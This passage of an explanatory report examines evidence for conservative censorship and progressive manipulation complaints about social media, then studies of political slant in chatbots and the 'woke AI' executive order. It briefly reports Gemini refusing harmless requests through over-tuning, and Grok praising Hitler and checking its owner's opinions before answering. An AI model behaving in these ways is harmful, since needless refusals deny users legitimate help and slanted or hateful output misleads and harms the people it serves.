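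Politicians also read the voters differently. Trahan counts more than 40 local measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, and says voters chose limits in all but one. She and Haven both treat the midterms as a mandate for AI rules. But people may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or land, without having any opinion about superintelligence. In August, Axios judged that AI was not a top issue for most voters apart from its link to electricity costs. If Republican and Democratic voters want similar rules, party leaders and donors are the main obstacle to a bipartisan law. Such a law may become harder to pass over time if voters are dividing as their leaders have.

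Each party is also divided over who should regulate AI. On the right, Sacks would let the companies set the pace of development, Johnson wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of AI laboratories to hold a summit before any vote, and Hawley has proposed the Energy Department as the regulator. On the left, Trahan wants independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, while Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department. If Congress created that department in 2027, an official chosen by Trump would decide which AI systems could be released, because his term lasts until January 2029.

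## How well the two complaints hold up

Both complaints rest on claims about the past decade, and researchers have now tested large parts of both. The conservative complaint about censorship implies that platforms treated right-wing users worse than other people who did the same things. The progressive complaint about manipulation implies that platforms, or outsiders who exploited them, changed what Americans believed and how they voted. Because these are claims about causes, a gap between two groups of users does not prove bias, and a large audience does not prove influence, without evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

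### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Conservatives are right that Twitter suspended their accounts more often. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study that he and four colleagues published in Nature. They randomly selected 9,000 of 100,000 people who had used election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half had posted #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

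The researchers then looked at what the same people had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Since many conservatives think fact-checkers lean left, the team repeated the exercise with ratings from ordinary people, balanced between the parties, and got a similar result. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the result was similar even when only Republicans rated the sites.

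A platform can apply the same rule to everyone and still suspend one party's users more often. Suppose it suspends a third of the users who often share links to unreliable sites, and nobody else, without knowing anyone's politics. If 12% of one party's users and 48% of the other's share such links, the platform will suspend 4% of the first party's users and 16% of the second's. To find bias, a researcher would have to compare users who behaved alike and check whether the platform suspended a larger share of the conservatives.

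The university's release sometimes claims more than that. David Rand, one of the researchers, says the gap is "not evidence of bias", while the release elsewhere accepts that the data cannot rule bias out. The more cautious wording is right, because the study removes one argument for bias but does not show that Twitter was fair. Twitter did not publish its reason for each suspension, and the period includes January 2021, when it removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the Capitol. Many of the users may have been suspended for reasons unrelated to news links.

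A rule can also be unfair because of what it forbids. Facebook's 2021 ban on the claim that Covid-19 was man-made applied to everyone, but it mostly affected conservatives, because more of them believed the claim. Their objection was that Facebook had no business settling the question, so consistent enforcement would not have answered it. Ratings of news sites do not help much in judging this objection, because a person who generally shares poor sources can still be entitled to make a particular argument.

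A newer study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), uses X's Community Notes instead of professional judges. It covers 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024, about 60% of them on posts by Republicans. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Among the notes that passed this test, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as for Democrats.

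A random sample of posts showed that Democrats still posted more than Republicans, so the gap in corrections does not simply reflect a larger number of Republicans on the site. Hostile volunteers also seem an unlikely cause. Partisans do try to get opponents corrected, as users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 passed. But if Democrats had been targeting Republicans unfairly, requiring agreement across parties should have narrowed the gap, and it widened instead. The evidence is weaker because volunteers choose which posts to check, and posts that more people see are more likely to attract a checker. Even so, few people think X under Elon Musk is biased against conservatives, and its notes still corrected them more often. Meta's move from fact-checkers to notes may change who judges posts without changing which party gets more corrections.

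### What the feeds promoted

Conservatives also suspect that ranking algorithms quietly push their posts down. Twitter could test this because, when it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group of nearly 2 million daily users with a sample of people on the ranked feed. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter. They measured amplification, where 0% means that people in the two groups were equally likely to see a politician's or party's posts, and 50% means that people on the ranked feed were 50% more likely to see them.

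The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, including the United States, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm also amplified right-leaning American news outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones, though the size of the difference depended on which of two media-bias ratings the researchers used.

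The link with party disappeared in a comparison of individual politicians instead of whole parties. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several of its politicians. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people without ranking and 150 with it, and no one sees both without ranking. If still no one sees both with ranking, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300. If 100 people now see both, it stays at 200. An algorithm can therefore increase every politician's reach by the same proportion and still increase one party's reach more than the other's.

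This study is strong evidence against the belief that Twitter's ranking held back the right in 2020. It does not cover deletions, labels or the list that kept Jay Bhattacharya's posts out of trending topics. It also does not prove that Twitter favoured the right. As with the suspension gap, the two sides may have behaved differently. Ranking promotes posts that people are likely to respond to, and right-wing parties may have posted more of them. Huszár and colleagues thought differences in the parties' strategies might explain the result but did not test this.

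Musk has changed how Twitter works since he bought it, so the 2020 figures may not describe X. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares users' ranked and chronological feeds from February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for posting style, verified status and whether the account had received Musk's attention. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt that the algorithm rewarded conservatives for their politics. The code may not have done so, but if Musk mostly gives his attention to people on the right, that is one way an owner's politics would shape the feed, and controlling for it hides part of what progressives are complaining about.

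A larger study from the summer of 2023, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that users saw in the ranked feed and in the chronological one (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more common, though liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both. The biggest change was in the sources of posts, with those from news organisations appearing 58% less often in the ranked feed and those from political activists 27% more often.

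During the 2024 election, researchers built automated accounts that posed as left-leaning, right-leaning and politically balanced users. According to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), X showed each partisan account more of its own side's leading voices and fewer of the other's, and the boost was slightly larger for left-leaning accounts. This suggests that X mostly shows people what it predicts they will like. Its ranked feed also leaned right in 2023, though by less than many Democrats assume.

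### What the emails can prove

These figures don't show whether officials pressured the companies, as critics charge. A platform could treat both parties evenly on average and still delete one post because the White House had complained about it, or it could be biased without any pressure from officials. The evidence on this charge is correspondence, most of it made public through the Missouri lawsuit and Jim Jordan's House committee.

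The correspondence shows that officials applied persistent pressure and that it sometimes worked. The most telling email is the reply to Nick Clegg about claims that the virus was man-made, because it is almost the only document in the record that gives a motive.

Most of the exchanges fit more than one explanation. In April 2021 White House staff complained about a video in which Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, questioned the Covid-19 vaccines. Facebook replied that the video did not qualify for removal but that it had halved the video's distribution for a week while waiting for fact-checkers. That looks like a concession to the White House, but it may have been routine, because Facebook had done something similar with the New York Post's laptop story in October 2020, when Donald Trump was president.

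The companies also often refused requests. A federal appeals court noted that they removed about half of the election posts the FBI flagged. Critics see a success rate no ordinary user could match, while defenders see proof that a platform could refuse the FBI. Both readings are fair, so the number does not settle whether the requests were coercive.

The Missouri lawsuit ended without a final ruling on that question, and nobody has worked out how many of the disputed posts the companies would have removed anyway. The number may be large, because the companies wrote many of their Covid-19 rules in 2020, before Biden took office.

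### Russian posts and Cambridge Analytica

The progressive case starts with large audience figures, such as the 126 million people whom Russian posts may have reached on Facebook. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examines how much such exposure mattered. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those that Twitter had traced to Russian accounts.

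The Russian posts were a small part of what people saw. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of them a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Even that average overstates what most respondents saw, since 1% of them accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already the most likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

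Exposure to the posts had no detectable link to changes in people's views or votes. The central estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote share among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a likely range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Even the largest gain in that range would not have decided the election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each, and Hillary Clinton needed all three. Only about a fifth of adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them is less than 0.2 points across the electorate. Even if every one of those votes had come from Clinton, and so counted double in the margin, they would not have changed the result in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

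The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They could not run an experiment, and they knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They did not study Facebook or Instagram, where the Russian agency was also active, or the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. They also suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage afterwards, by convincing Americans that it had worked and that the election was therefore suspect.

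The best source on Cambridge Analytica is the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law. Its officers searched the firm's London offices in March 2018 and seized about 700 terabytes of data. In October 2018 the regulator fined Facebook £500,000, then the legal maximum, for failing to protect users' information. Facebook later paid without admitting liability.

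The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used standard methods and widely available software to predict how people might vote. Its claim to have 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million Americans may have been exaggerated, and some of its own staff doubted that the predictions were accurate. She found no evidence that it had worked on the Brexit campaign, apart from some early enquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party. But the firm had planned to move its data abroad to escape regulators. Cambridge Analytica and Facebook mishandled people's data on an enormous scale, as progressives say, but the idea that psychological profiles won the 2016 election comes mainly from the company's own advertising.

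### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 campaign, when Meta let a team of academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's researchers took part and ran the systems, but Meta could not block any result. The academics controlled the analysis and the text of the papers, took no money, and published their plans in advance.

To test the effect of ranking, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the effect of echo chambers, in which people hear mostly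 from those who agree with them. For some of their 23,377 participants, they cut the share of content from politically similar friends, pages and groups from about 54% to 36%. This had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitudes measured, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

The team published two further results in 2026. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues showed participants about 70% less from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This had no measurable effect on beliefs, even among the people who had been seeing the most from those sources. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of some of their 62,831 participants, and also detected no effect on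 attitudes, turnout or votes.

The advertising study also helps explain why targeted advertising has small effects despite the worry about it. Campaigns mostly aimed their advertisements at their own supporters. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for money, and only about a quarter tried to persuade anyone. Small effects can still be worth paying for. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that an extra $1,000 of advertising brought in at most 8.7 new voters, compared with an earlier estimate of six votes for the same money spent on television.

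Only the most drastic experiment found a possible effect on votes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, offered some heavy users $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before election day, and compared them with people who left for one week. Leaving had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or belief in the election's legitimacy. But people who left Facebook may have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump. Nieman Lab (2024) reported a drop of 0.026 on a scale where a Trump vote counts as 1 and a Biden vote as minus 1, which amounts to 2.6 points off Trump's margin in that group.

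The estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set beforehand, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would matter, since Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each. It would also suggest that Facebook helped Trump, the opposite of what most Republicans believe. The result is too uncertain to be strong evidence for either side.

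### What small effects leave open

These experiments are the best available evidence against the idea that Facebook's feed was rapidly radicalising its users, but their findings apply more narrowly than the headlines suggested.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the 2020 election, many of them to limit false claims of fraud. Guess's team had reported that the ranked feed showed people about 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the emergency measures were in force. Much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures that Meta later dropped. This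 weakens the Guess team's finding about what people saw more than its finding about what they thought.

Switching an algorithm off is also a poor way to find out what switching it on did. Gauthier and colleagues showed this on X, without the company's cooperation, by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. As on Facebook, people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 points more likely to prioritise Republican policy issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

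The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving that feed, so the effect does not reverse. If Facebook worked in a similar way, the 2020 experiments came years too late to detect the effect.

The X result depends on roughly 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and they may respond to ranking differently from everyone else. The changes in opinion were modest, appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and did not extend to party loyalty or dislike of the other party. Still, the result is the best evidence so far that a feed can change political opinion, and X's owner later campaigned for the candidate who benefited.

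Experiments on individuals also miss changes that affect everyone at once. If ranking rewards outrage, politicians and journalists will produce more of it, and people with chronological feeds will see it too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the 2020 work. In its own experiment, people on Twitter reported how they felt after reading each post, and posts chosen by the ranking algorithm left them thinking worse of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. It is unknown whether such reactions last.

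An effect can also be too small to detect in a sample of 20,000 and still be large across a country. In 2010 Facebook showed a reminder to vote to 61 million Americans. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, it directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and about 280,000 more through their close friends, which is fewer than one extra voter for every 170 people who received the message. The reminder did not favour either party, but a company that showed one only to supporters of its preferred candidate could change a close election, and outsiders would struggle to notice. There is no good evidence that any company has done this. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reports that no major platform has admitted to secretly experimenting on its users' feeds since Facebook's researchers published a study of emotional posts in 2014.

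Progressives also complain about social media's effects on well-being, not only on votes and attitudes. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines several experiments in which adults left Facebook and finds that doing so made them slightly happier on average, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The documents that Frances Haugen released concerned teenage girls on Instagram, whom none of these experiments studied.

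### Which claims survive

The table sorts the main claims by how well the evidence supports them.

| | Well supported | Weak | Not testable with the evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Twitter suspended Trump supporters far more often than Biden supporters; officials pressed platforms over lawful posts, and Facebook gave in at least once | The gap in suspensions proves political bias; Twitter's ranking held back the right | Whether moderators treated identical posts differently; how many removals depended on official pressure |
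| Manipulation | Facebook broke its privacy promises; Russian agents posed as Americans on a large scale; X's feed moved some users' policy views to the right in 2023 | Russian posts on Twitter or Cambridge Analytica's profiles decided the 2016 election; Facebook's feed quickly polarised its users | What a decade of ranked feeds did to the whole country; whether a company has ever secretly tilted a feed before an election |

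The claims in the last column are unsettled for different reasons. No experiment can compare the United States with a version of itself that never had Facebook, so the long-term effect of ranked feeds will stay a matter of judgement. The answers to the questions about moderators and hidden changes are in the companies' records, but outsiders now have less access than they did. X ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. As of 2024, Facebook had made no updates since 2022 to the dataset that Bagchi's team used.

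People can reasonably distrust these companies without believing any of the claims in the "weak" column. Trust depends on whether a company keeps its word and lets others check its conduct, and both parties have solid grounds for complaint about that. Conservatives can point out that Facebook deleted an argument partly because officials wanted it gone, and progressives can point out that it misled users about privacy while under a government order not to. Neither has to show that anyone's vote changed, which may be why reassuring studies have done little for the industry's reputation.

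Meta's 63 emergency changes in 2020 support both complaints. Conservatives can object that the company quietly decided which news voters should see in the weeks after a presidential election. Progressives can object that it found a way to reduce misinformation and then gave it up, which some employees have said it did for the sake of growth. The public still does not know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what they did.

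## Political bias in chatbots and the government's response

The argument about how social media companies treat conservatives spread to AI in February 2024. Early that month, Google let users of its chatbot, Gemini, create pictures of people. Users who asked for historical figures got pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms, Black Vikings and female popes. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google turned the feature off within weeks, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable".

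Image generators learn from pictures on the internet, and without correction they tend to draw doctors and executives as white men. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then in charge of search, said Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had made no exception for requests where a range made no sense. He said the tuning had also made Gemini so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Many conservatives saw the episode as a worse form of the bias they had long complained about in content moderation, because Gemini had made the pictures itself.

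### How a model acquires a slant

A chatbot can pick up political leanings at several stages. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text that the company has chosen, mostly from the internet. Workers then score the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Retraining the model takes time and money, but the company can rewrite the system prompt in minutes.

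Some developers use the later stages of training to reduce political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the company's model, Claude, for traits such as discussing politics without sounding conservative or liberal. Claude's system prompt also includes instructions to avoid unrequested political opinions.

A chatbot can develop a political slant without anyone intending it. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests several causes. Developers teach models to rely on expert bodies, whose views on vaccines or climate change sound liberal in American politics. They also sell the same model around the world, including in countries where conservatives support public health care. When developers train a model to avoid racist abuse, it may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative opinions that appear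 beside such abuse online. This last idea is plausible but largely untested.

### Questionnaires and short answers

Early studies gave chatbots the quizzes people take to find out where they stand politically. The best known, the Political Compass, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Large models usually scored as economically left and socially libertarian.

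Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested how much that result depends on the way researchers ask the questions. They gave the quiz to eight models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably, so a single run can mislead.

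The researchers also worked out the quiz's unpublished scoring rules by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. In their design, which shuffles the order of the options, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option scores in the exact centre. A central score can come from a model with moderate answers or from one whose answers don't depend on the statements.

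For a Washington Post test in June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked the models behind several chatbots to answer political questions in writing instead. He limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab that is meant to have conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones.

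OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. The LessWrong author reproduced them, but only by copying the Post's instructions. The table shows how often two models gave only left-leaning arguments as the author removed those instructions one step at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
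| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, an idea most Republicans would not support. An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. By a stricter standard, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned at least slightly left, compared with about 30% of Claude's. Other AI models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the answers, though the author checked samples by hand. At least OpenAI's model does lean left, but the headline figure of 80% mostly reflects the limits the Post imposed.

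### What users of each party notice

Another way to measure bias is to ask the public. For *Measuring Perceived Slant* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they thought nearly every model's answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots).

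The agreement between parties is the study's most useful finding, because it makes the complaint hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. People in both parties might still be mistaking facts for opinions, but the researchers thought this unlikely because most of the questions were about values, which facts cannot settle. They also found that simply telling the models to take a neutral stance partly remedied the problem. Users saw less slant, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models.

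A chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion can show no visible slant and still satisfy nobody. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore define neutrality by whether people on opposite sides of an issue approve of an answer. They first rule out any answer if another would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. Of the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, the most neutral has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

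To test the definition, they chose 20 divisive policy questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and took ten prompts on each from Reddit posts. They collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had OpenAI's GPT write an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. The participants gave 208,152 ratings of how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". In the table, 0 means strong disagreement with that statement, 0.5 a neutral rating and 1 strong agreement.

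| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which no other answer beat it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35 |
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75 |
| Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50 |
| GPT, told to balance | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT had the widest gap. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had almost no gap, but the balanced answer pleased both sides more than Grok did. Each side rated the balanced answer less than 10% below one that argued only for its own view. The drop was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, where some people disliked seeing the other side's case at all.

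The lean also varied by subject. Conservatives preferred most of the models' ordinary answers on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. These findings suggest that companies could make their chatbots acceptable to both parties without making them much less appealing. The researchers limited the study to questions of values. The method works less well for factual disputes, because an answer could win equal approval from both sides by being vague about the evidence.

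The companies report smaller problems. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but that total includes answers to nonpolitical requests such as recipes and computer code. On about 500 test questions covering 100 topics, it found moderate bias when the wording was emotionally charged, and about 30% less bias in GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

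Anthropic measured whether models help both sides equally by sending them 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for each party's health policy, and grading whether the two answers were equally thorough. Gemini scored 97%, Grok 96%, Claude 94% or 95% depending on the version, GPT-5 89% and Llama 66%. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when asked for its opinion, which helps explain why these scores look better than the Post's.

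### Grok

Progressives point to Grok as evidence that an owner's politics can shape a chatbot. Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI, a term conservatives use for progressive views on race and gender that they regard as dogma. In July 2025, days after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and withdrew the instruction. That month, users also noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

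Tests of Grok's everyday politics have produced mixed results. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Stray and colleagues found that its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

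A study from October 2026 found a much stronger lean. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok and GPT to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said does not show what people see in ChatGPT.

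Grok's choices seem to depend on what it finds online. It drew on a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and on the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of Grok's requests. A test without web search could miss much of Grok's slant, which may be one reason the studies disagree. The studies also tested different versions of Grok.

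Whether a chatbot seems slanted also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models, including GPT, which Americans see as left-leaning, usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. The sixth, Grok, stood out on migration, crime and gender.

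### What suspicion does to a chatbot's influence

Accusations of bias, fair or not, affect how people use chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a US experiment from December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 people who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi).

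People who saw no warning moved 1.20 points away from their belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the warning and the photograph moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who abandoned the belief entirely was 34% in the first group and 22% in the second. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued harder. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between the parties.

The researchers tested one short conversation on economic subjects and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Still, the results suggest that politicians can weaken a chatbot's influence over their supporters by calling it biased, even when its information is accurate. Politicians and activists on both sides now give such warnings. Trump and Musk call AI woke, prominent Democrats have warned that it reproduces racial and gender bias, and left-wing organisers have started a "QuitGPT" campaign over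 political donations by AI companies and their executives.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump turned the conservative complaint into a purchasing rule on 23 July 2025. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites the Gemini episode without naming Google.

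The order's wording is narrower than its title suggests. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them, so a company may comply by publishing its system prompt and test results. Most of the political lean that researchers have measured in chatbots is probably unintentional, so the neutrality principle barely addresses it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump went further when he signed the order, urging "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

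The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to require four things from every seller:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a document summarising the model's training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

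Agencies may also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. They can end the contract if the company refuses to correct a violation. Russell Vought, the office's director, dropped "such as DEI" from his version of the neutrality principle. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the guidance there too. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. It does not define bias or set a passing score.

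Agencies then had to write the principles into contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include them in all new requests and orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had already proposed going further in March. Its draft would have let officials test models for bias without revealing how they tested them, and cancel contracts based on the results, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

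Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that lobbied against the GSA's wording, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained that the standards were vague and pointed out that a language model produces probable answers and cannot guarantee a correct one. It asked for a duty of reasonable effort instead, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

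They won much of what they wanted. The final clause mostly omits "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But officials can still test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose. They can also now suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon kept the original language. On 20 October a senior official told its buyers that compliance with the order was mandatory and gave them template wording to enforce the principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

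The companies also published the bias tests described above, but not all of that work was a response to the order. Anthropic had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024 and had reported on political bias since February 2025, months before Trump signed the order.

### Buying a product or pressing its maker

Supporters of Trump's order argue that the government may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters or answer citizens' questions is speaking through it, and taxpayers of both parties pay for the service. Studies have found a political lean in chatbots that Democrats notice too, so officials have a reason to check for it. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate the private market, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell to the government.

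Critics reply that a neutrality test is itself jawboning, which conservatives accused Biden's officials of. The standard is vague and the penalty is the loss of federal business, so a cautious company may avoid any answer that could annoy the administration. All the order's examples of bias come from the left. Hall, one of the researchers who measured perceived slant, wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid sliding into government censorship. He added that without better tools, technology executives will decide a model's politics.

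In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It held that the government may decide what its own programmes do but may not use funding to control what recipients say elsewhere. A special system prompt for federal users would probably be allowed, because it leaves the public version alone. But the GSA clause also covers how a contractor will "design, train, and configure" its model. Companies generally sell one underlying model to everyone, so a demand about training could change the answers that private users receive.

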